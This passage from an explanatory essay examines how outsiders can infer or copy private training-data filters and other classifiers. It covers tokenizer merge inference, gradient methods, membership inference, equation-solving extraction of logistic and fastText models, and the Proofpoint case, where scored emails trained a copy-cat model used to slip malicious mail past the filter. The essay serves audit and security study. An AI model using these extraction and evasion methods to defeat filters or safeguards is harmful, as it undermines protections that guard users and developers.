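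Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, realised that this order limits what the training text can have been. Suppose a tokenizer learned from English prose and computer code, and e is the share of prose. An outsider takes a sample of each and counts some pairs per 10,000 characters (again, the figures are invented):

| Pair | In prose | In code |
|---|---|---|
| t, h | 300 | 100 |
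| semicolon, line break | 50 | 500 |
| i, n | 250 | 60 |

If the first merge was "t, h", that pair must have been more common in the mixture than the semicolon pair:

300e + 100(1 − e) ≥ 50e + 500(1 − e),

which means that e is at least 0.62. If the second merge was the semicolon pair, it must have been more common than "i, n":

50e + 500(1 − e) ≥ 250e + 60(1 − e),

so e is at most 0.69. (A real calculation recounts the pairs after each merge.) Two merges have already narrowed the share of prose to between 62% and 69%, and a real tokenizer has thousands more. Because the outsider's samples differ a little from the original text, some of the inequalities will conflict. Hayase and colleagues therefore solve for the shares that break them by the smallest total amount.

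They tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With five natural languages, the estimated shares were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points, compared with about 20 points for random guesses. With five types of source (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code), the typical error was about 1.3 points. Languages are easier to tell apart because they use very different letter combinations, while English books and web pages share most of their vocabulary.

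The samples have to resemble the tokenizer's training text. When Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on web pages in ten languages but counted pairs in Wikipedia articles, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7. This matters for a private filter because an outsider would have to count pairs in pages the filter may have rejected.

The method was also applied to commercial tokenizers. It estimated that GPT-3.5's tokenizer was trained on 63% code, and that the tokenizer for an early version of Anthropic's Claude was trained on 58%. It put non-English text at 39% of the training data for GPT-4o's tokenizer, up from 3% for GPT-3.5's. Estimates like these would clearly show that a developer had kept only English pages. A quality filter is harder to identify this way because it chooses among English web pages, and the method is least accurate at separating types of English text.

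It is also often unclear whether the tokenizer's training text went through the filter. Developers need a tokenizer before they can train the model, and may build it from whatever text they already have. Meta reported that it trained the first LLaMA model on 82% web text and 4.5% books. Hayase and colleagues estimated that the model's tokenizer was trained on 11% web text and 23% books, and they suspect Meta used different data for the two.

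Developers also reuse tokenizers. GPT-3 uses the tokenizer OpenAI built for GPT-2, so its merges reveal nothing about the Common Crawl filter that OpenAI made later. They may still reflect the filter's positive examples, because GPT-2 was trained on WebText, and Hayase and colleagues estimate that about 15% of the tokenizer's text resembled books. DCLM's models use the tokenizer of GPT-NeoX, an older open model trained on the Pile, so its merges reflect another group's corpus rather than DCLM's filter. Llama 3's tokenizer copies its first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5 and adds 27,744 of its own, so only the added ones reflect Meta's choice of data.

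### Working back from the weights

Some companies publish a model's weights but not its training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find suitable replacement data for such models. Their method, SELECT, needs a large pool of public text to search and two versions of a model, from before and after fine-tuning (a shorter round of training on a more specific dataset).

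Each training example pushes the weights in some direction, which an outsider can calculate as a gradient. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the direction in which the whole fine-tuning dataset pushed them. SELECT has the fine-tuned model label the texts in the pool, calculates the push from each, and picks texts one at a time so that their combined push points the same way as the actual change in the weights. Picking the texts that match best individually works badly because they tend to be near-copies of one another. Since the right direction may change during training, SELECT also constructs artificial intermediate checkpoints by averaging the old and new weights in different proportions.

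Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models to sort texts into categories. They then used SELECT to choose 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained new models on them. The table shows the new models' accuracy.

| Task | 1,000 random passages | 1,000 chosen by SELECT | The real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News by topic (4 categories) | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Encyclopedia entries by type (14) | 40% | 60% | 88% |
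| Film reviews by sentiment (2) | 55% | 64% | 81% |

SELECT found useful data, but not the original data. On one measure of distance between two sets of texts, its choices for the news task were 1.07 from the real dataset. That is only slightly closer than random passages (1.11) and much farther than a set made up entirely of real training examples (0.685). A competitor would therefore gain a good deal from these choices, but an auditor would learn very little about which texts the developer had used.

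Using the method to study a data filter would be much harder. The filter acts on pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from web text, so the "before" weights would be the developer's random starting values. Companies that release a finished model have little reason to release those. Morris and colleagues also worked with 10,000 training examples, whereas pretraining uses billions of documents, and subtracting one set of weights from the other cannot preserve much about each document. However, SELECT did better when the pool contained some of the real training examples, which is encouraging because the raw crawl contains nearly every web page that the filter kept.

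*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction to estimate the proportions of each category in the training data instead of finding documents. It takes a few labelled examples from each category and measures how strongly each category pushes the weights from the old model towards the new one. The better version also fine-tunes many small models on known mixtures and trains a network to convert these measurements into shares. The average error per category was 4.6 percentage points for BERT, an older language model, and 10.4 points for the smallest GPT-2. Guessing that all categories were equally common gave an error of 15.4 points. The method uses artificial intermediate versions of the model, and it beat a variant that used real ones. This is strange because the real versions ought to contain more information, and it suggests that nobody yet understands very well what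 the measurements reflect.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on only 5,000 examples at a time, with categories such as news topics and review scores. A survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, still lists "inverse data mixing" among exploratory research directions.

### Testing single documents

Membership inference tests whether a particular document was in a model's training data. If it worked well on web pages, an outsider could take a sample of the raw crawl, label each page as used or unused, and train a surrogate filter on the labels. The simplest test measures how well the model predicts the document, on the theory that it should do better on text it has already seen. Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen document from outside the training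 data. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

Early results were misleadingly good. One popular benchmark used old Wikipedia articles as the training documents and articles written after the model's training as the comparison documents, so a classifier could tell them apart by vocabulary. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a simple word-counting classifier with no access to the model identified 94.7% of the training documents while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, which beat every published attack on that benchmark.

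Wang and colleagues built a fairer test from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the order of the training data and copies of the models from partway through training. They took a copy from near the end of the first pass through the data and compared documents it had already been trained on with documents that came later. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups should not differ in any other way, and classifiers based on word counts could not tell them apart. They also tried six attack methods on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and got AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly better than guessing.

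Those six methods need little compute. Another attack, LiRA, needs more because it trains many reference models, some with the document in question and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles more. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on parts of C4 to test how well LiRA could do. With 128 reference models per attack, and target models that had seen each document once, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model, with about a billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.553.

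A document is easier to detect when the model has trained on it twice. For a model of 44 million parameters, Hayes and colleagues halved the training set and went through it twice, which raised the attack's AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. A developer that repeats its best sources several times would therefore make them easier to detect than the ordinary web pages its filter selects. Few outsiders could run this attack on a large commercial model, because each reference model should have the same design as the target and a similar training run.

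### Why the labels make a poor training set

Suppose an outsider could match the AUC of 0.553 that Hayes and colleagues got for their largest model. If the scores of used and unused pages follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off would label about 54% of each group correctly. In a raw crawl where the filter kept 10% of pages, only about 11% of the pages labelled "used" would really have been used. Even an AUC of 0.7 would raise this to about 17%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that, for models that do not overfit, LiRA's positive results also become much less reliable when the evaluation assumes a realistic proportion of training documents, although its scores still rank documents in a meaningful order.

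The errors in the labels are not random. If they were, a classifier could average them out. With labels that are right 54% of the time, it would need very roughly 200 times as many examples as with perfect ones, and the raw crawl has enough. But short, formulaic pages are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. Hayes and colleagues also found that a document's length, and how late in training it appeared, affect how easily the attack detects it. A surrogate trained on such labels would partly learn which pages are easy to detect, and more examples would reinforce that.

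Near-copies cause further errors. If the filter rejected a page but kept another that quoted most of it, a test may label the rejected page as used. In a sense the label is correct, because the model was still trained on most of the page's text.

How well a model predicts a kind of text may be more informative about its data filter than whether it has seen a particular page. Mansour and Heckel trained one small model on FineWeb and another on FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a filter selected for educational content. They measured each model's perplexity, a score for prediction error (lower is better).

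| | Perplexity on FineWeb | Perplexity on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on FineWeb | 34.4 | 28.9 |
| Model trained on FineWeb-Edu | 45.1 | 23.7 |

A model trained on filtered text predicts the kind of text the filter keeps better than a model trained on unfiltered text does, and predicts ordinary web pages worse. An outsider who had a private model's weights and a similar model trained on unfiltered text could score any page by comparing how well the two predict it. For ideal models, the private model's probability for page x divided by the other model's would be k(x)/K, where k(x) is the page's keep probability and K is the overall keep rate. A classifier trained on kept and raw documents estimates the same ratio.

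This comparison might work better than membership inference because it does not depend on the model remembering individual pages. But the figures above are averages over 1,000 documents per corpus, and scores for single pages would be far noisier. The two models would also have to be similar in size, design and training, or the results would reflect those differences too. Like that classifier, the comparison would also reflect the rest of the pipeline, not only the filter.

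### One gap, several possible causes

An outsider who finds that a model does unusually badly on questions about some subject can't tell from that alone whether a filter removed the relevant pages. The crawl may have contained few of them, or deduplication may have removed them because many were copies of one another. The developer may also have given their source a low weight in the mixture, or trained the finished model to avoid the subject.

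For a subject that makes up a small part of the data, the share that an outsider observes is roughly a product:

share in the crawl × deduplication × filter × mixture weight × later training.

Each factor after the first compares pages on the subject with average pages, so a filter factor of 0.2 means that the filter kept them a fifth as often. Here are four imaginary developers who all start with a subject that fills 1% of the crawl:

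| Developer | Deduplication | Filter | Mixture weight | Later training | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2% |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |

Only developer A's filter treats the subject differently, but the four models would look the same in this respect. Better estimates of the observed share would not help, because the estimate in every row is already exact. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that the data fit several explanations and more of the same data would not rule any of them out.

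An outsider can estimate some of the factors separately. They can measure how common a subject is in Common Crawl, though many developers also run their own crawlers. They can also run a standard deduplication program on the same pages to estimate the effect of deduplication. The mixture weights are harder to separate from the filter. Mansour and Heckel point out that their classifiers have trouble distinguishing two corpora that combine the same sources in different proportions, since a text from a shared source could belong to either. Halving the weight of web data would leave a developer with the same amount of web text as making the filter twice as strict about web pages, although the stricter filter would leave a different selection of pages.

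Later training can change a model's output a great deal, even with little data. Mansour and Heckel collected several assistants' answers to the same set of questions and trained classifiers to tell the assistants apart. This was easy for most pairs, but their standard classifier could not distinguish GPT-4o from DeepSeek-V3, and a much stronger one was still wrong 30% of the time. They suspected that DeepSeek had fine-tuned its model on GPT-4o's answers to those questions. To test whether this could cause such a resemblance, they fine-tuned another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers. The stronger classifier's accuracy at telling Qwen from GPT-4o fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. An assistant's style is therefore weak evidence about the web pages it was first trained on.

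The surest way to isolate a filter's effect is to train two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered. OpenAI noticed through such a comparison that DALL·E 2's filters had made women appear less often in the generated images. Outsiders can do this with a public filter, but for a private one they would need the developer to release both models.

Developers sometimes disclose details of their filters. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, and said it had filtered their pretraining data for hazardous content by reusing a filter from an earlier model. Nobody could have established this from the weights. If gpt-oss seemed to lack knowledge of a dangerous subject, the filter would be a natural explanation, but OpenAI also trains its assistants to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can be mistaken for ignorance.

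The statement also connects the two models, so researchers who learn about the filter from gpt-oss would also learn something about the earlier model, which they cannot inspect directly because OpenAI did not publish its weights. To learn much, they would need to separate the filter's effect from that of later training. For that, they would want a copy of gpt-oss from before the later training, or some of the filter's decisions on documents.

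## Copying a classifier by observing its scores

Copying a classifier is much easier for an outsider who can submit documents and read their scores than for one who must work backwards from a trained model. For some kinds of classifier, a few dozen scores are enough to build a perfect copy. Developers do not offer this access to their private data filters, but the most common type of filter would be simple to copy if they did. A commercial spam filter once accidentally exposed its scores to outsiders.

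### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression, the type of classifier behind GPT-3's filter, gives each feature of a document a weight. It adds up the weighted features and a constant, then converts the total into a probability. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that an outsider can run this calculation backwards. If an input gets the score p, then

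ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

where the x's are the input's features, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. The left side, called the log-odds, follows directly from the score. The outsider chose the input and so knows its features. Each score therefore gives one linear equation. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable inputs are enough to find them all.

Suppose a filter counts only two words, "because" and "checkout", and an outsider submits three pages (the figures are invented):

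| Page | Uses of "because" | Uses of "checkout" | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.269 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.018 | −4 |

The first page gives b = −1. The second gives w₁ + b = 1, so w₁ = 2, and the third gives w₂ + b = −4, so w₂ = −3. The outsider can now work out the score of any other page. A page that uses "because" twice and "checkout" once has log-odds of 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, which is a score of 0.5.

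Some sets of three pages would not have worked. If the first page had used neither word, the second had used each word once and the third had used each word twice, the third equation would have followed from the first two, and the outsider would have learned nothing new from it. Inputs chosen at random almost always avoid this problem.

Tramèr and colleagues first tried the method on logistic models they had trained on public datasets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 for the largest model, which had 112 features. Each copy classified every tested input the same way as its target, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth. The researchers then copied models through two commercial services, attacking only models they had trained in their own accounts.

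| Service | Type of model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Personal records, to predict income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |

All three copies matched their targets on every tested input, and copying the two Amazon models cost 7 and 15 cents. The BigML model needed a different method because it was a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of questions and gives the same score to every input that reaches the same end point. Those scores don't yield useful equations, so the researchers treated each score as a label for an end point and changed one feature at a time to see where the label changed.

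Another difficulty was that Amazon's service converted some features before using them and only partly documented how. For example, it replaced exact numbers with ranges. The researchers found the edges of the ranges by varying a number until the score jumped. They did not test classifiers that read text, but they expected word counts to be easy to work out too.

The number of queries needed to copy a classifier depends on how many features it has, not on how much data it was trained on. An outsider with enough scores could therefore copy a quality filter without learning anything about its positive examples, which seem to be the most important part of the recipe.

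### When only verdicts are visible

If a service hid its scores and returned only "keep" or "reject", an outsider would learn which side of the boundary an input falls on, but not how far away it is. In the two-word example, with a threshold of 0.5, the boundary is the line 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 1 = 0. Doubling all three numbers gives the same line, so the outsider can't learn their size from verdicts alone, but can learn their ratios, which are enough to predict every verdict.

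To find the boundary, the outsider starts with one accepted input and one rejected input, tests the point halfway between them, and repeats the process with whichever half still contains the boundary. Twenty steps narrow the gap by a factor of about a million. For two features, two boundary points found this way determine the line.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a method of this kind that Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published in 2005. It needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations from scores did. They also tried retraining a copy in rounds, each time querying the inputs that the current copy classified with the least certainty. This took 827 queries on average and produced copies that agreed with their targets on more than 99% of tested inputs.

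Rounding the scores is a milder defence. On logistic models with several classes, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but the copies were still far better than those made from verdicts alone.

The halving method also assumes that the outsider can set each feature to any value, but a word can appear on a page only a whole number of times. Lowd and Meek noted that their attack fails when the outsider cannot control the features directly. On the models that Tramèr and colleagues tried, the retraining method did about as well with that restriction as without it, so hiding the scores makes copying harder but does not prevent it.

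### One number per word

A fastText filter with only two classes, such as DCLM's, is no more complicated than logistic regression. It stores a vector for each word, but each vector reduces to a single number.

Take a page with n features, counting every word and every pair of neighbouring words, including repeats. Let aᵢ be the vector for feature i. FastText averages these vectors:

h = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n.

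The classifier holds one more vector for each class, which we can call b_keep and b_reject. Its raw score for a class is the dot product of that class's vector with h, meaning that it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. With two classes, the softmax function turns the raw scores into a probability that depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v·h)), where v = b_keep − b_reject.

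The page's log-odds are therefore v·h. Taking the dot product of v with an average gives the same result as averaging the separate dot products, so

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n, where sᵢ = v·aᵢ.

Because v and aᵢ don't change after training, each word or word pair has the same number sᵢ on every page. A page's log-odds are the average of these numbers over all the words and word pairs on it.

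For example, let v = (2, −1) and ignore word pairs. If "because" has the vector (1.5, 1), its number is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2. If "checkout" has (−1, 1), its number is −3, and if "the" has (0.5, 1), its number is 0. A page containing "because" and "checkout" once each and "the" twice has log-odds of (2 − 3 + 0 + 0) / 4 = −0.25 and a score of 0.44. Averaging the vectors first gives h = (0.375, 1), and v·h is again −0.25.

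The outsider can reproduce the filter from these numbers alone, without the original vectors. If each vector has 100 entries, a list with one number per vector is a hundredth the size of the original table.

Equation-solving therefore works on fastText as it does on logistic regression, but with far more unknowns. Exactly copying a filter with ten million slots for word pairs, as in the version Joulin and colleagues described, would take somewhat more than ten million scored pages, which would cost about $1,000 at Amazon's 2016 price. A good approximation should take far fewer pages, because common words and pairs make up most ordinary text. Its errors would fall mainly on pages full of unusual vocabulary, which is a drawback for anyone studying a filter for technical or hazardous material.

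Rounding may protect this kind of filter more than it protected the models that Tramèr and colleagues tested. In Ostendorff's sample of websites, the median DCLM score for English sites was only 0.0005. If scores were rounded to four decimal places, the log-odds of such a page would still be known to lie between about −7.7 and −7.5. If they were rounded to two, the score would become zero and the page would provide no equation to solve.

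Other designs could be even easier to copy than fastText. A developer might use a public embedding model to turn each page into 768 numbers and train only a logistic layer on top. An outsider who knew which embedding model it was could calculate these numbers for any page, and would need only 769 scores to find the logistic layer's private parameters. This would not work if the developer had also retrained the embedding model.

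The list of numbers, which is easier to inspect than most neural networks, would be more useful to an auditor than a copy that only gave the right verdicts. The auditor could look up a dialect's words and constructions and see which ones lower a page's score.

### Finding one accepted input

Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) distinguishes precisely between copying a classifier and getting something past it. Copying a classifier means being able to predict the label it gives every input, while a spammer needs only one message that the classifier accepts and that still works as spam.

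The second condition matters because an ordinary business letter will get through a spam filter but won't sell anything. Lowd and Meek therefore measured how far each input is from what the adversary would ideally send. The adversary has to find an accepted input whose distance from that ideal is close to the lowest possible, and the number of yes-or-no queries must grow no faster than some polynomial in the number of features.

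They proved that linear classifiers allow this under certain conditions. If features can take any value and the cost is the sum of the changes to each feature, the adversary can get as close to the lowest cost as they like. If features are only present or absent and every change costs the same, the adversary can find an input that costs at most twice the minimum, without working out the classifier's weights.

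Later research supports the same conclusion. Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments in which a copy agreed with its target on only about 80% of inputs, yet inputs designed to fool the copy usually fooled the target too. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a similar case involving Kaspersky's antivirus software. Researchers labelled a collection of files with the software's verdicts and trained a substitute on them. Most of the files they altered to fool the substitute also got past the real detector.

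A low-fidelity surrogate may therefore be good enough for a manipulator who can check the results, even if it is useless to an auditor. The Kaspersky researchers had to test their altered files on the real product to learn which ones worked.

### The Proofpoint case

Proofpoint sells software that screens companies' incoming email. Its Email Protection product wrote several scores into each message's header, a block of technical information that email programs normally hide. The sender usually can't see the header that the recipient's system adds, but if the address doesn't exist, the recipient's mail server may return the message with that header attached. Anyone could collect scores by sending messages to nonexistent addresses at Proofpoint's customers.

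Will Pearce and Nick Landers presented an attack based on this in *42* (2019), a talk at the security conference DerbyCon. They also released their code and the scored emails, which *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes as a way to make "a copy-cat model for abuse".

According to MITRE's catalogue, the researchers sent many emails through the system and collected the scores. They checked how the different scores correlated and chose one called "mlxlogscore", which was related to the scores for spam and phishing. It usually ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer messages. They then trained a neural network to predict it from the words in each email. From this copy they learned which words raised the score, such as "calculation" and "asset", and which lowered it, such as "software" and "unsub". They used these findings to write malicious emails that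 got favourable scores from the real system.

AVID (2023), a database of weaknesses in AI systems, describes the target as giving each word in an email a numerical score. If so, the target may have worked much like the filters in the previous examples, and solving equations could have produced a closer copy than training a neural network. Proofpoint has said little about the model's form.

In March 2020 MITRE listed the flaw as *CVE-2019-20634* in its public register of software vulnerabilities. Its severity rating is 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low and reflects a possible small leak of confidential information but no other damage.

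Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) gives three main reasons why the copy would be of little use to an attacker. One is that the company updates its spam rules every five minutes. This would protect the filter if each update changed the scores substantially, but the company does not say how much they change. A filter that kept reversing how it scored "unsub" every few minutes would work poorly, so much of what a copy learns probably stays true for weeks or months. The attack supports this, since the researchers' new emails still scored well after the time it took to collect scores, train a model and write the emails. An attacker could also keep collecting scores and updating the copy as long as the scores remained visible.

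Proofpoint also argues that other engines take part in the decision. It says that the vast majority of its customers also use a newer engine, which updates in real time and separately for each recipient. This is a better defence, because a copy of one engine cannot predict the combined verdict of two, and anyone who collected scores from many recipients would be mixing the outputs of many models. But it doesn't apply to the minority of customers who use only the older engine. It also doesn't show that nobody could copy the newer engine, only that this method would not work on it.

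The company also says that "mlxlogscore" is an interim result, which the product does not use directly to block spam. This weakens MITRE's case, because MITRE infers from the good scores that the emails bypassed the system, and a message could do well on an interim score and still end up in the spam folder. However, the researchers picked that score because it was related to the others, and an interim score can be a good target if it largely determines the final one. Neither MITRE nor Proofpoint reports how strong the relationship is, and it might be weaker for emails written specifically to raise the interim score than for ordinary mail.

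Proofpoint's practical advice is more convincing than any of these arguments. It told customers to reject messages to non-existent addresses before they reach the mail server that returns them. Attackers had been getting the scores from the message headers, and Proofpoint said customers could remove the scores without affecting how well the product worked.

### Extraction and its defences since 2025

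Most recent research on copying models concerns large language models that companies offer as a service. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that recovering all the weights of a model with billions of parameters is still impractical. Attackers instead collect the model's answers and train a smaller model to imitate them. A fastText filter is an older kind of model and much easier to copy, because its scores determine everything that matters about its weights.

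A company can defend against copying by watching for suspicious patterns of queries, altering its answers so that they make poor training material, or hiding a statistical signal in the answers that will show up in any model trained on them. It can also examine a suspected copy afterwards. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten such defences in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, mostly with 1,000 queries per attack, and found none that worked reliably.

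One method of altering answers hampered an attack that generated its own questions, but had little effect on two other attacks. Two of the query-monitoring detectors detected the first attack because its questions, which came from templates and follow-ups, looked different from ordinary traffic. They mostly missed an attacker who asked normal questions from a fixed list. The hidden signals often did not appear in the copies, and the test for suspected copies did not consistently rank real copies above unrelated models.

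Liu and colleagues also compared six attacks, and their results show the same split between accuracy and fidelity that Jagielski and colleagues had described. Two of the copies, one trained on the target's full answers and the other on short answers extracted from them, each averaged about 61% on a set of standard tests. On a measure of how closely their wording resembled the target's, the first scored 0.337 and the second 0.073. Both were already capable models before the copying, so the 61% does not measure how much they gained from it.

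### Why a data filter is harder to question

An outsider cannot query a developer's private data filter. The closest substitute is to publish a web page, wait for a crawler to collect it, and look for signs that the developer trained on it.

| | Amazon's service | Proofpoint's spam filter | Private data filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| How outsiders submit an input | Send it to the service | Send an email | Publish a page and hope that a crawler collects it |
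| What they get back | A precise score | A score in a returned header | At best, the page's presence in a released corpus |
| Typical delay | A tenth of a second | However long the email takes to return | Months or longer |
| What else affects the result | How the service converts the features | Other spam engines | Every other stage of the pipeline |

Delay rules out a binary search for the filter's boundary, because each query depends on the previous answer. If every answer took six months, twenty steps would take ten years, and the developer would probably have replaced the filter long before then. The delay wouldn't stop equation-solving, since the outsider can submit all the inputs at once, but that method needs scores, which the outsider doesn't have here.

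The filter's verdicts are also hard to obtain unless the developer releases its corpus. With only the trained model, the outsider would have to use membership inference, which tests whether a page was in the training data and is barely better than guessing for a single page. If each test were right 54% of the time, the outsider would need about 400 independent tests to be 95% sure of one verdict. Publishing 400 versions of the page would not provide 400 independent tests, because deduplication would remove most of the versions, and the filter might give different verdicts on those different enough to remain.

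The other pipeline stages have much the same effect as Proofpoint's additional engines. A page may be missing because an earlier stage removed it, so an outsider would be trying to infer one classifier's weights from the combined results of several stages.

In other ways a data filter is the easier target. A released corpus contains millions or billions of verdicts, which anyone can study without paying for queries or attracting attention. The defences that Liu and colleagues tested would not help, because there are no queries to monitor or answers to alter. The verdicts also don't go out of date, because later changes to the filter don't affect which pages are in a corpus it has already filtered. Frequent updates, Proofpoint's nearest equivalent to changing a key, would therefore protect only future corpora.

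A developer could also reveal the scores, as Proofpoint did. Some open corpora include a quality score for each document. If a company released such a corpus but kept its fastText filter private, each document would supply an equation in the filter's unknown numbers. A few hundred million documents would supply many more equations than unknowns, though some of the rarest words and pairs might never appear in the corpus. The scores would also come from the classifier alone, so the other stages of the pipeline would no longer affect the result.

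Using the same classifier in a product would also expose it. A company that had trained a classifier to remove hazardous documents might reasonably use it to screen customers' messages too. Customers could then submit any text and see within seconds whether the classifier flagged it. Even if they saw only that result and not the score, they would have the kind of access that Lowd and Meek assumed, and the filter would lose most of the protection it gets from running privately.

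## Kerckhoffs' principle applied to data filters

A data filter is hard to question mainly because its developer runs it in private. Security engineers have long distrusted protection that depends on secrecy. Their usual rule, Kerckhoffs' principle, is that a system should stay secure even when its opponents know everything about it except a replaceable key. This rule from cryptography is awkward to apply to data filters because a filter has no obvious key.

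### What Kerckhoffs and Shannon claimed

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, listed six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use for years. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs' principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the physical parts of the system, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines, not the key. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who cite the principle often forget the part about changing the key.

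Kerckhoffs reasoned that if many officers carry a code dictionary, the enemy may capture it in any battle, even if nobody betrays it. He mentions a Spaniard who stole the cipher of Suchet, one of Napoleon's commanders in Spain, and used it to help his countrymen retake Lérida. Officers can agree on a new key much more easily than an army can issue a new dictionary. But Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys "a deceptive advantage", because an army could not count on being able to change them throughout a long campaign.

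Claude Shannon put the principle into mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He assumed that the enemy knows every encryption the system allows and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender chose. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and also realistic, since users should expect the enemy to work out their system eventually. If the enemy is unsure which type of cipher the sender used, the type counts as part of the key.

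In Shannon's theory, secrecy comes entirely from the other keys the sender might have chosen, so a system with only one possible key has none. Many keys don't guarantee secrecy, though. A cipher that swaps each letter for another has 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, yet Shannon estimated that roughly 30 letters of an English message are enough to identify the right key. A filter with ten million weights also has an enormous number of possible settings, but we can't infer from that number how much evidence someone would need to copy it.

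Neither author claimed that hiding a design is useless, or that everyone should publish their designs. Kerckhoffs' second requirement was only that a system stay secure if the enemy captured it. He did also want the French army to adopt a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy, partly because officers who had learned to break ciphers would stop making the mistakes that give keys away.

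### The argument against relying on a secret filter

Applied to data filters, the argument has four premises:

1. Outsiders will eventually obtain the secret or infer it.
2. Once the secret is out, the developer cannot easily replace it.
3. Security should therefore rest on something small and replaceable.
4. If the developer publishes everything else, outsiders will find faults in it.

The premise that secret designs eventually leak is weaker for filters than for military ciphers, because a filter can stay on a few machines inside one company instead of being carried into battle. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 seems to have stayed private for six years. But an outsider may not need the file, because a detailed description, a released corpus or a set of scores can reveal much of the filter's behaviour. The developer may also never learn that an outsider has worked it out. CERIAS's *Security Through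 Obscurity*, a 2008 blog post by the security researcher Gene Spafford, warns that an attacker who discovers a secret design without revealing it can go on exploiting it. If a company releases no corpus and barely describes its filter, it is still prudent to assume that the filter will eventually be exposed, but nobody has shown how likely that is.

Spafford calls a secret design "brittle", a term he takes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, because it offers little or no protection once someone discovers it. Replacing a discovered filter does not remove text that it has already let through, although a developer could argue that replacement is easy because it can retrain a fastText classifier in minutes, and that Proofpoint updates its spam rules frequently. If someone used a copy of the old filter to get a document into the corpus, the document stays there until the developer filters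 the corpus again, and any model trained on it in the meantime keeps whatever it learned. The new filter may also make most of the same decisions as the old one.

A small secret is easier to guard than a large one, and its strength is easier to calculate. In a comment on Spafford's post, the computer scientist Ed Felten notes that one can work out the exact odds of guessing a random key, but not the odds of guessing a secret algorithm. Each guess at a random 128-bit key has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right, a figure no one could calculate for a secret recipe.

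The best objection to relying on a key alone for security is that hiding the rest of the system also helps. Spafford himself argues that secrecy makes attackers work harder and may expose them when they probe the system. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, generally favour openness and object to obscurity as the main protection, but they agree that hiding a well-designed system can make it harder to attack. A developer can therefore reasonably hide a filter that would still work if everyone knew it. However, attackers are less likely to be caught studying a filter than probing most other systems, because they can study a released corpus without touching the developer's computers.

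There is some direct evidence that scrutiny finds faults in filters. Because DCLM's classifier is public, Godey and colleagues could show that it favours leaked exam questions. Deas and colleagues could test 14 filters for dialect bias because they could obtain them. But publication only helps if somebody looks for faults. Simson Garfinkel, who wrote a security book with Spafford, wrote in a comment on the same post that open code is safer only if people audit it and get the faults fixed. Publication also lets attackers study the filter.

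Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, use game theory to study who would find a flaw first. In their model, good hackers report flaws and bad hackers exploit them. Each hacker chooses one system to examine, or none. Only closed systems take effort to examine. A hacker's chance of being first depends on their skill relative to everyone else examining the same system. Bad hackers usually gain more from a flaw, so they are more willing to put in the effort to examine a closed system.

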